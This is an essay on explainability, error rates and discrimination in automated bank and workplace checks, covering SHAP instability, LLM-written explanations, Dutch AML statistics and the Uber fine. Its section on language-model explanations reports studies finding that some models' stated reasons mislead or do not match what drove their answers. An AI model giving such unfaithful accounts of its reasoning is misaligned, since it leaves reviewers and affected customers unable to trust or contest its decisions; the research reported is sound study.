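Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, while another run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account and credit history. Across several datasets and kinds of model, the top reasons changed substantially between runs, sometimes including the leading one, and an improved sampling method did not prevent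 this. One cause is that SHAP replaces the inputs it leaves out with values from a sample of other people (100 in these tests), and each run draws a new sample.

If a bank always used the same sample, a customer who asked twice would get the same explanation, but it might still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues found that one method reduced the variation between runs, but its explanations could differ sharply from a reference based on the full training data.

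Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point. The models were almost equally accurate, but SHAP ranked only some of the inputs consistently across them, and the consistency of an input's rank depended on its importance. A bank should therefore check which reasons survive retraining before it gives them to a customer.

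Data preparation can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping age, a numerical input, into bands moved its SHAP attribution by more than the method's random noise in all six conditions tested, while the model's decision changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases. Two banks that make nearly identical decisions could therefore give noticeably different reasons for them.

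Some results are more reassuring. In *CredWise* (2026), a credit model's overall ranking of inputs was almost the same in 2017 and 2018 (correlation 0.996). *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) measured how consistently SHAP ranked the inputs of fraud detection models across different samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model built from decision trees scored 0.99, but two kinds of neural network scored about 0.50. The decision tree result is encouraging for the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops, which mainly used decision trees.

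However, these rankings are averages over many customers, and they can be stable even when the explanations for individual customers are not. In Pratama and Tseng's model, income was the third most important input overall, but its effect went in the same direction for only 53% of the applicants they examined. A general statement that high income lowers risk would have been wrong for nearly half of them.

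A bank that relies on attributions should use an exact calculation where its model allows one and choose the comparison group before any dispute. It should save the result with the decision and name only reasons that appear consistently across several runs. These steps would not settle every disagreement, but the bank could show that it had not picked a convenient answer afterwards.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

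The Court requires an explanation so that people can contest decisions, but computer scientists have mostly designed counterfactuals to help people get a better decision next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls this recourse and distinguishes it from contestability, which means having grounds to demand that the last decision be revoked.

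Like Górski, they accept that a counterfactual can support a discrimination claim. They are more pessimistic about using counterfactuals to find mistakes in the data or the calculation, because this is inefficient.

Suppose the bank has recorded the wrong country for the importer's supplier. If it tells her that the system would not have flagged her without the payments to a high-risk country, she can reply that the supplier is in Italy. If it tells her only that smaller cash deposits would have avoided the flag, which is also true, she will probably never discover the mistake. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" to describe a company picking whichever true counterfactual suits it. A bank could do this unintentionally, because many programs look for the "smallest" change, and someone has to decide how to compare €1,670 in cash with a change of country.

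As a remedy, they propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. This could work well for credit but would be dangerous in money-laundering checks. A customer with ten tests could halve the range between €0 and €5,000 each time and locate the cash threshold to within about €5. It would be safer for the data protection authority or a complaints body to run the tests for the customer.

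Huang and Grote make a philosophical argument and do not test it experimentally. The studies of SHAP and LIME above compared explanations with models or with each other. None of them gave explanations to real customers and counted the errors those customers found, so they cannot show whether a more stable attribution would help anyone win a dispute. A list of the values the bank recorded for the inputs that mattered is probably the most useful thing it can send to help customers find errors in the data. With that list, the importer would immediately spot the wrong country, whichever method had ranked the inputs.

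### Explanations written by language models

Few customers could understand a table of attributions, so a company may want a language model to turn it into a letter describing another system's result. A language model that recommends closing an account may also have to explain its own recommendation, which is a different and harder task.

Pratama and Tseng tested the first of these tasks with a small, 2.7-billion-parameter model. They gave it the main factors behind one loan applicant's 94% risk of default and prompted it to describe how each changed the risk. The model wrote that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing increased the risk, although the attributions showed that all three reduced it, and it omitted the most important factor, the size of the loan. This was a single case, so it gives no failure rate, and current models are much stronger. But the text read well, and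 no automatic check compared it with the attributions.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how 20 models, including some of the strongest, explained refusals under fixed rules, such as those for US food assistance and public housing. Often several rules each justified the refusal on their own, so a correct explanation could still leave out something the applicant needed to fix. A bank may likewise restrict an account because of both an expired passport and missing ownership details. If its letter mentions only the passport, the customer will renew it and find the account still restricted.

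Arunkumar measured how often changing the facts cited in a language model's explanation could reverse a refusal that had several causes. This worked in 23% to 70% of cases for small open models and 92% to 99% for the strongest commercial ones. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking another language model to check the stated reasons did not reveal these failures, because the reasons were usually correct. Results improved when the prompt asked for every rule behind the refusal, and three of the smaller models averaged 95% when they were given the full list of reasons. A bank should therefore work out the reasons from its own rules and use the language model only to phrase them.

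When a language model explains its own recommendation, a reviewer has no separate table to compare the text with. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations indirectly. A model answered a question, such as whether a person described in census data earned more than $50,000, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different person, with and without the explanation. If the explanation reflects how the model decides, it should improve the predictions.

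The explanations helped predict the answers of all 18 models, removing 11% to 37% of prediction errors, so they contain real information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, and the figure was still around 7% for frontier models. The explanations are therefore useful for finding patterns over thousands of cases, but not good enough to establish why a bank closed one person's account.

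Examining a model's internal activity does not yet solve this. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, edited the prompt and reran the model to find the cause. They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped an AI agent predict the effect of such edits. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The researchers also found cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match what had driven its answer.

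Rerunning the model with altered facts gives more direct evidence and is affordable. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about $1 to $2. If an agent's stated reason for recommending closure of the importer's account is her new foreign buyer, the bank can remove the buyer from a copy of the file and run the agent 30 times. If the agent still recommends closure every time, the buyer was probably not the decisive reason.

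In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a similar check into a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. Each claim the system wrote had to cite evidence, and its decision and reasons had to change sensibly when the facts changed. On synthetic data, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations, 0.88 for whether the evidence supported the claims and 0.76 on the altered facts. The system was better at citing documents than at giving reasons that matched its behaviour.

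An AI-written case narrative usually mixes claims about the account with claims about the software. An analyst can check "Most of the money left within a day" against the importer's payments, but those payments cannot confirm that "the system recommended closure because the money left within a day." *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), which describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports, presents the model's step-by-step reasoning as a source of transparency. That reasoning may help an investigator review the draft, but the bank should not treat it as a record of what caused the output.

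*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the language model may describe a transaction as suspicious only if its SHAP attribution exceeds a set level. This should stop the model from inventing reasons, but if the attributions are unstable, the text will be too. A high attribution also shows only that a transaction raised the score, not that it was suspicious.

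If an analyst adopts the narrative without much thought, the bank will have to defend it as the real basis for the decision. The bank cannot do that convincingly unless it has tested the stated reasons on the system that produced them.

### Simple models and lost accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, companies should use models that people can understand from the start instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. The instability of attributions supports her argument. The Court's wording does too, because a bank that can read its model doesn't have to guess which procedure it "actually applied".

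In *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about airline passenger data, the Court of Justice held that authorities could not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. According to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, the Court was concerned that nobody might be able to understand why such a program had produced a match, which could deprive passengers of an effective remedy. The ruling rests on a directive that requires "pre-determined" criteria, so it does not ban complex models in banks. But a bank customer who cannot find out why a system matched her has the same difficulty challenging the match in court.

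The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes, and Pratama and Tseng's results give it some support. They measured how well each model ranked defaulting borrowers above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.866, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) 0.940, and their most complex system 0.954. At the thresholds they chose, logistic regression would have wrongly refused 570 of 5,095 good borrowers, compared with 44 for the random forest. Most of those 570 people would surely prefer an accurate decision to a clear explanation of a wrong one. Logistic regression also missed more of the borrowers who later defaulted.

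On the same figures, the most complex system did only slightly better than the random forest. Out of 6,517 applications, it caught six more defaults and wrongly refused four fewer people. A bank would struggle to justify using a less readable model for so small a gain. Plain logistic regression also understates how well simple models can perform, because developers can often improve it by sorting inputs into bands or adding a few well-chosen combinations of them. A bank should therefore compare its complex model with the best simple one it can build.

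Accuracy is also harder to measure in money-laundering work, because a bank seldom learns whether its suspicions were right. A complex model trained on past alerts may score better than a simpler one only because it reproduces analysts' decisions more closely, including their mistakes. The bank would then have a model that is harder to understand and doesn't necessarily catch more criminals.

A model with a simple formula can also be hard to explain. If one of the importer's three inputs were an "adverse media score" from a language model, an employee could read its weight but not explain a score of 0.8. A logistic regression with 400 weights would also be too complex for an employee to follow. To count as simple, a model needs few enough inputs for an employee to follow, and each must be a fact that the customer could recognise and dispute.

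A complex model is easiest to defend when it only ranks alerts, because an analyst then examines the evidence and gives their own reasons. If software alone stops a payment on money-laundering grounds, the bank should prefer an interpretable model unless it can show that a complex one is substantially more accurate. Fraud checks on instant payments are the hardest case, because no one can review the payment first and a less accurate model would let more thefts through or block more honest customers' payments. Many banks will reasonably keep a complex model for these checks, but they should save the inputs and model version with each refusal and test the reasons on that version before sending them to the customer.

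## Error rates and discrimination in automated flags

A bank can explain a flag well and still be wrong about the customer. The GDPR's accuracy principle is easy to apply to a passport number but harder to apply to a risk score, which is a prediction. If a model gives an importer a 73% probability of laundering money, the figure is neither true nor false at that moment, and finding out later that she was honest would not prove it wrong.

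### Accuracy and fairness of a prediction

The accuracy principle clearly covers the inputs, so a score is inaccurate if it is based on the wrong country for the importer's supplier. The bank also has to record the score as an estimate, not as a finding that she launders money.

The accuracy principle may also require the model to predict well, but this is less clear. In *Nowak*, a case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong answer is accurate data because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew. A risk score is supposed to show how likely someone is to launder money, so a model whose scores bear little relation to the truth arguably produces inaccurate data, even if the bank's file correctly records that the model produced 0.73. Recital 71 of the GDPR supports this reading because it calls for appropriate statistical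 methods. One test is calibration, which means that about 73% of customers who score about 0.73 should turn out to be launderers.

The GDPR does not define fairness, but whether automated flags are fair should depend at least partly on who bears the errors. A system that wrongly flags a random 1% of honest customers each year spreads the burden across many people, but if it flags the same 1% every year, those people may find it hard to keep a bank account.

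### False alerts when offences are rare

Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers launder money. Its system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Launderers | Honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or 8.3%, are right. In general, the share of correct alerts is

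p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of customers who launder money, s is the share of launderers the system catches, and f is the share of honest customers it flags. When p is very small, f matters far more than s. Catching every launderer would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9.1%. For half the alerts to be right, the bank would have to cut f from 1% to about 0.09%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate, because it classifies 98.99% of customers correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

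Real systems may do worse. People in the field believe that 98% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. At that rate, a bank that catches the same 900 launderers would raise 45,000 alerts and flag 4.4% of its honest customers. Machine learning can reduce these errors. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* describes a pilot at Singapore's United Overseas Bank in which true positives in transaction monitoring rose by 5% and false positives fell by 40%. In name screening, false positives fell by more than half. With the same monitoring gains, the bank in our example would raise 945 correct alerts and 26,460 false ones. It would flag 17,640 fewer honest customers, but 96.6% of its alerts would still be false.

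Both figures are uncertain. The 98% is based on belief rather than measurement. Banks also usually count an alert as true when an analyst escalates or reports it, even though this does not prove a crime.

Official statistics measure what happens after companies file reports. In the Netherlands, companies report "unusual" transactions, and the financial intelligence unit decides which of them are suspicious. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that the unit declared 14% of reports suspicious in 2020 and 3% in 2024. In 2025 the unit received over 3 million reports and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, again about 3%, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026).

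The 97% of reports that the unit did not declare suspicious were not necessarily mistaken. Reports come from all kinds of companies, and 60% of those in 2025 were compulsory because the transaction met a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000. The unit also lacks the staff to examine every report and keeps no record of which ones it has looked at, so a report that it never declared suspicious may have gone unread. A declaration that a transaction is suspicious also does not mean that anyone proved a crime. In 47,047 of the 92,043 cases, the unit had matched the transaction to a person whom investigators already suspected.

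### Learning from past alerts

A bank rarely finds out whether it was right to report a customer. The Dutch financial intelligence unit holds feedback sessions on how clearly banks write their reports, but it told the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) that it has no legal basis for explaining why it classed a particular transaction as suspicious. The unit has one relationship manager for the whole banking sector.

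The labels for training a model therefore come mostly from analysts' decisions. They mark honest customers as launderers if the bank reported them and treat launderers it never noticed as honest, and the model learns both errors.

Suppose two groups of 100,000 customers each contain 100 money launderers. Under its old rules, a bank sends 10,000 people from the first group to analysts and 5,000 from the second. The rules detect laundering no better than chance, so analysts find ten launderers in the first group and five in the second. A model trained on these cases rates the first group as twice as risky, and the bank checks that group even more closely the next year.

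The bank could discover the mistake by comparing results per check, because analysts found one launderer per 1,000 checks in each group. But this works only if the bank knows who was laundering money. If it knows only whom its analysts reported, and they were less willing to believe explanations from the first group, the comparison will make the bias look justified.

Such labels can depend heavily on things other than crime, as Dutch reporting figures show. Reports from credit card companies rose from 10,771 in 2023 to over 420,000 in 2024 because the central bank had told the companies to report all fraud, retrospectively if necessary. In 2025, according to FIU-the Netherlands, one money transfer company added two countries to its high-risk list and then had to report all past transactions linked to them. A model trained on that company's reports would learn to treat any payment to those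 countries as suspicious.

The quality of the reasoning behind a report also varies. The Algemene Rekenkamer scored 647 non-fraud reports from 2023 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages for five larger banks ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. At one large bank, quality fell considerably in a week when it filed unusually many reports, mainly because staff used standard phrases. In a fictional example the auditors based on real files, a customer deposits €19,000 in cash and says it came from wedding guests. The bank notes that such gifts are normal in the customer's culture but reports the deposit anyway because it cannot rule out money laundering, so the customer gets the same label in the training data as a reported drug dealer.

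A bank could get better labels by investigating some customers whom its system did not flag, but this takes a lot of work when offences are rare. In the table above, analysts would have to examine nearly 10,000 unflagged customers to find one launderer, and almost all the others would have to answer intrusive questions despite having done nothing wrong. Excluding reports that contain no specific reasons would also improve the labels, with less work.

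### Evidence of discrimination in Dutch bank checks

Discrimination in banks' checks has been studied unusually closely in the Netherlands. Most of the evidence covers the checks as a whole, including fixed rules and employees' decisions, so it cannot show how much AI contributes to any discrimination.

The most direct evidence comes from the Algemene Rekenkamer, which sampled 1,015 reports that eight banks filed in 2023. It checked the names in 217 reports of suspected money laundering and found that 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name. About 28% of the Dutch population was born abroad or has at least one parent who was. If the same share of the population had foreign-sounding names, banks would be reporting people with such names about four times as often as others.

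That ratio is only a rough guide, because a name is an imperfect sign of origin and the banks' customers may differ from the population. The auditors also note that banks must apply sanctions law and lists of high-risk countries, which explains part of the difference. They could not tell whether these rules explain all of it, because they did not examine the banks' own criteria. They call the result an indication of discrimination, which seems a reasonable description.

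The auditors also asked customers about their experiences. Restaurants, bars and hotels carry a higher risk of money laundering because they handle a lot of cash, yet 70% of 149 such businesses said their bank had never checked them. Mosques reported frequent questions, including about domestic transfers that did not involve cash collections. Mosques and churches founded by migrants described more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. This comparison rests on interviews with umbrella organisations, because too few congregations answered a questionnaire.

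In July 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that ING had discriminated against two customers (Dutch News, *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names*, 2024). ING had blocked one customer's transfer of €100 because the recipient had an Arabic name. It repeatedly blocked the other's payments because the descriptions contained her husband's foreign name. Privacy-Web's *ING discrimineert twee klanten door betalingen te blokkeren en controleren* reports that ING asked for his full name, address and date of birth each time, and gave no substantive answer to her complaint. Sanctions law has no minimum amount, so a bank may well have to screen a payment of €100. The problem was that the blocking "predominantly happens when account holders are of non-Dutch extraction", as the institute found (Dutch News, 2025).

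Surveys can show how many customers feel discriminated against, but not whether the bank acted unlawfully. Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025), in *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen*, surveyed 4,643 people for the finance ministry. Among the 2,524 who had dealt with a bank or payment firm in the previous two years, 4.9% felt they had experienced discrimination, down from 6.5% a year earlier. The figure was 9% for people with a non-European migration background and 4% for those with none. Excessive checks were the most common reason. But the survey also covered mortgages and loans, and respondents mentioned age and financial situation more often than origin, so the figures are not specific to compliance checks.

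In a self-assessment by the Dutch Banking Association, banks reported little or no structural discrimination and hardly any complaints. The finance minister told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024) that it was hard to draw conclusions from banks' descriptions of their own work. The minister added that banks sometimes asked questions that no law requires, such as how long a customer had lived in the Netherlands.

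The lack of complaints is weak evidence that banks do not discriminate. The Dutch central bank (DNB) surveyed 25 banks for *Countering discrimination by banks in Wwft-compliance*, and over half had received no complaints about discrimination. DNB concluded that customers seem reluctant to complain. Customers also cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. For example, an importer whose bank asks her for invoices does not know whether it also asked a competitor with a Dutch surname.

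The Dutch conduct supervisor, AFM, examined five banks for *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026). All five now acknowledge that customers experience discrimination, though most said that accepting this had taken time. AFM warns that AI can reproduce and amplify existing inequalities.

### How neutral data stand in for origin or religion

A bank can remove nationality, religion and names from a model and still treat people differently by origin, because other data carry much of the same information. DNB gives the example of Senegal, which it describes as a high-risk country. A bank must look more closely at anyone who sends money there, but it may not run extra checks on a customer living in the Netherlands merely because they have Senegalese nationality.

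The distinction is clear in law but matters less in practice. Suppose 20,000 of a bank's million customers have family roots in a high-risk country, and half of them send money there, compared with 1% of the other 980,000. A rule that flags these payments will flag 10,000 people in the first group and 9,800 in the second. Customers with roots there are therefore 50 times as likely to be flagged, even though the rule doesn't use origin. A learned model can produce the same disparity from less obvious data, such as cash deposits during Ramadan or many small transfers between relatives.

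Name screening can have a similar effect. Sanctions lists contain many Arabic and Russian names, so software that looks for similar names will produce more false matches for people with such names. The bank has to use the name, but it can reduce the harm by also comparing dates of birth and by recording whom it has already cleared, so that customers do not have to identify the same person repeatedly, as ING's customer did with her husband.

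Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. It can be lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Dutch equality body (now the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) rejected the use of postcodes in mortgage lending in 2006, but accepted them for life insurance premiums in 2014, partly because the premiums varied little. Banks say that their checks take no account of ethnicity or religion and that they do not choose which countries count as high-risk. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, the national coordinator against discrimination and racism replies that discrimination need not be intentional. The law does not require intent, so the banks would do better to argue that the checks are justified.

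To make that defence, a bank needs evidence that the checks work. The Algemene Rekenkamer argues that a risk-based system could justify treating groups differently if it demonstrably works, but that a necessary part of the justification is missing because nobody knows whether the Dutch system works. A bank can readily justify a check that the law itself requires, as with payments to listed countries. Its justification is much weaker when the check relies on a pattern that its model learned from past reports, because those reports cannot show that the pattern finds criminals.

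Even good evidence would not settle what counts as equal treatment. Suppose 0.2% of one group and 0.1% of another launder money, and a bank's system catches 90% of launderers in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest people in each group, 15.3% of alerts are correct in the first group but only 8.3% in the second. The bank could make alerts equally reliable by flagging 2% of honest people in the first group, but they would then face twice the risk of a false alert because of what other members of their group do. While offence rates differ and the system catches the same share of launderers in each group, the bank cannot equalise both the rate of false flags and the reliability of alerts. Equal rates of false flags seem closer to what the GDPR means by fairness, since the regulation protects individuals, but no court has chosen between the two measures.

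### Testing for bias with sensitive data

A bank needs to know its customers' ethnic origin or religion to compare error rates across those groups. To prevent discrimination, Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of such data, but a bank may need the data to check whether it discriminates.

The AMLR does not clearly solve this. Article 76(1) will allow the processing of sensitive data only where strictly necessary for preventing money laundering, and a fairness test mainly protects customers. The bank could argue that biased alerts waste analysts' time and so weaken prevention, but relying on that argument would be risky.

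Article 76(2) of the European Union's regulation bans discriminatory outcomes, which gives banks a reason to test for them. However, the ban covers only decisions taken "on the basis of those data", meaning sensitive data. Read narrowly, it does not cover a rule that flags payments to Senegal. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts can receive the same protection as sensitive data, so a court might extend the ban to payment patterns that reveal origin or religion. General equality law applies in either case.

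The AI Act offers a more direct route to using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, which excluded money-laundering checks because they are not on the high-risk list. The 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, put the exception in a new Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it now also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems, which should include a bank that runs a monitoring model. The organisation may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. It must also limit reuse of the data, keep them highly secure, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

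The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had raised concerns about the extension in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they asked legislators to keep the "strictly necessary" standard, define the scope clearly and require robust safeguards. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which summarises the earlier proposal, refers only to "necessary" processing for the newly covered organisations, so the authorities seem to have secured the stricter wording. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards.

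A bank that recorded every customer's religion for a fairness test would create a dangerous file, so the concern is reasonable. But without any such data, indirect discrimination is very hard to prove or correct. It is better to keep the test small and separate from the bank's other work, so that customers' answers never reach the analysts or the model.

The exception in Article 4a applies only to AI, and the AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that merely follows rules written by people. A bank could use the exception to test a learned model but not a fixed rule about cash deposits, even though the rule may discriminate just as much. The exception also does not provide the data needed for the test. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the GDPR otherwise continues to apply, so the bank still needs an Article 6 ground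 and cannot simply guess customers' religion from their names.

Some tests need no sensitive data about real people. The bank can run the same invented payment twice, once to "Jan de Vries" and once to "Mohamed Aziz", and see whether the software stops only one. Such a test could reveal a problem like ING's. Because it works with synthetic data, the bank could not claim that real data were strictly necessary for it. But the test would not show whether payment patterns serve as a proxy for origin.

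To compare how often its system wrongly flags customers of different origins, a bank could ask a sample of customers to state their origin voluntarily, with explicit consent. This approach would also cover systems that use fixed rules. Launderers are so rare that the share of a group the system flags is nearly the same as the share it flags wrongly, so the bank would not need to know who launders money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 people from each group. A large bank could survey that many, though customers who distrust the bank may be the least willing to answer.

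## Automated fraud and misconduct checks on workers

Companies also use software to look for fraud and misconduct among their employees and freelancers. The GDPR protects these workers as it protects customers, but they depend on the company for income and can rarely refuse its checks.

### What the systems do

Ride-hailing apps record where each driver goes and which trips they accept. Software can compare a driver's route with the expected one and flag an unnecessary detour, or flag drivers who accept trips they never complete. The platform can link these flags to drivers' accounts, so that a driver stops receiving new trips on suspicion alone.

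Banks and brokers monitor their traders' messages to comply with EU law. Market abuse rules require them to detect and report suspicious trading, such as insider dealing, and rules for investment firms require them to record calls and messages about trades. Older software searches for phrases such as "call me on my mobile". Newer tools use a language model to flag conversations that suggest someone is passing on inside information. If 1,000 traders each send 200 messages a day and the software wrongly flags one message in a thousand, reviewers receive 200 false alerts daily. The market abuse rules require an appropriate level of human analysis, so a bank cannot leave the whole task to software.

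Data-leak detection covers far more of the staff. The software uses fixed rules to search outgoing emails, uploads and copies to USB sticks for card numbers or confidential files. A learned model may also compare an employee's downloads with her past downloads or her colleagues', and flag her if she suddenly copies 3,000 client records. She may be about to join a competitor or preparing for an audit. The software can stop the transfer or lock her out of the system until somebody has checked.

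Companies can also use language models to sort whistleblowers' reports by subject and urgency. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months, and have an impartial person or department follow it up diligently. Software may therefore move a report of bribery to the top of the queue, but it should not close a report that nobody has read. The company must also keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. A model that can search both reports and staff emails would endanger this confidentiality, because it might identify the author of an anonymous report by their writing style.

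### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber over the first of these systems, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to Sterling, in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion in 2023. Uber's fine is nearly 1,700 times the one that Hamburg's authority imposed for unexplained credit card refusals, and well over twice NatWest's penalty for poor monitoring. Compliance departments can no longer assume that the risk of data protection fines is negligible compared with the risk of penalties for poor monitoring.

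The case began when 171 drivers in France turned to the human rights league LDH, which complained on their behalf to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, states that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped it.

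The Dutch authority found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority therefore did not have to decide how thorough a review must be, unlike the Amsterdam appeal court in 2023, which found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 of the GDPR by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

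Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that fraud blocks were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also said that it had never automated permanent removals, and that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago.

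Press reports differ somewhat on Uber's account of permanent removals. Sterling reports that Uber said it had "never" automated them, whereas Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that it "no longer" removes drivers by software alone. The reporting may explain the difference, and a court will have better evidence of Uber's practice.

The figure of 126 covers only low ratings in one year, so it does not show how many drivers lost work because of a fraud flag. The authority has not published a total either, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A small number could justify a smaller fine, but it would not make any of the decisions lawful. A review before permanent removal also does not resolve the finding on temporary blocks, because the driver has already lost income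 by then. PPC Land quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being."

Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026 recorded no final court decision, and no ruling had become public by early December. The fine, which is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover against a maximum of 4%, may well be reduced. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

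### What the finding would mean for frozen bank accounts

For banks, the reasoning on temporary blocks matters more than the amount of the fine. The CNIL explains that the blocks significantly affected drivers because they could not make trips or earn money while their accounts were blocked. If the courts uphold this reasoning, a bank could not defend an automatic freeze just because it was temporary. It would have to consider what the customer was unable to do during the freeze.

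Freezing a bank account is most like blocking a driver when the customer earns a living through the account. A market trader whose card payments go into a frozen account may be unable to buy stock for the next morning, much as a blocked driver cannot take the next passenger. An employee with a second account elsewhere might not even notice an overnight freeze. A bank usually knows which accounts belong to businesses and which receive a salary, so it could set shorter time limits and faster human review for those.

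It remains unclear how short a block can be and still count as significant. Neither the CNIL nor the European Data Protection Board gives a minimum length, and Uber's word "brief" could mean ten minutes or two days. A ten-minute freeze would rarely have a significant effect on anyone, so the decision does not amount to a ban on every automatic block.

Banks also have a better argument than platforms for acting before a person reviews the case. When software flags a detour, the passenger has usually finished the trip, so the platform loses little by waiting an hour for an employee to check. A thief with a stolen phone can empty an account in that hour. The contract exception may therefore cover a short fraud freeze. In money-laundering checks, freezing a whole account for weeks starts to resemble refusing to continue the relationship, a decision that will require meaningful human intervention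 under the AMLR.

The finding on Article 13 is easier to apply. If software can freeze accounts by itself, and the freeze counts as an automated decision, the bank must tell customers in advance that this may happen, on what kinds of grounds, and with what consequences. The tipping-off ban does not prevent this, because a general notice reveals nothing about any particular customer.

### Why consent rarely works, and what Article 88 adds

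The data protection authorities consider consent an unsuitable legal basis for most processing at work, because few employees can refuse their employer without worrying about the consequences. They accept it where refusing has no adverse consequences, for example when a film crew visits an office and anyone who does not want to appear can use an equivalent desk elsewhere. Misconduct checks do not meet this condition, so employers cannot rely on workers' consent for them.

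Employers mostly rely on the same two legal grounds that banks use for customers, legal obligation and legitimate interest. Legal obligation covers the monitoring of messages about trades, because the law requires firms to record them and look for market abuse, but it does not cover a trader's personal messages to her husband. Data-leak detection usually relies on legitimate interest, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure but does not require them to score every employee's downloads. Scanning for card numbers intrudes much less than profiling each employee's habits.

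Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements, including agreements between a company and its works council. These rules must contain specific measures to protect workers' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, particularly regarding transparency, data transfers within a corporate group, and monitoring at work.

The Court of Justice has limited what national rules and works agreements can do under Article 88 of the GDPR. In March 2023, in a case about livestreamed lessons at schools in Hesse, it held that a national rule under Article 88 cannot merely repeat the GDPR's general conditions. In December 2024, it held that a German works agreement on personnel software also had to respect the GDPR's principles and legal grounds, and that courts may review such an agreement in full. An employer and a works council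 therefore cannot use an agreement to authorise monitoring that the GDPR prohibits.

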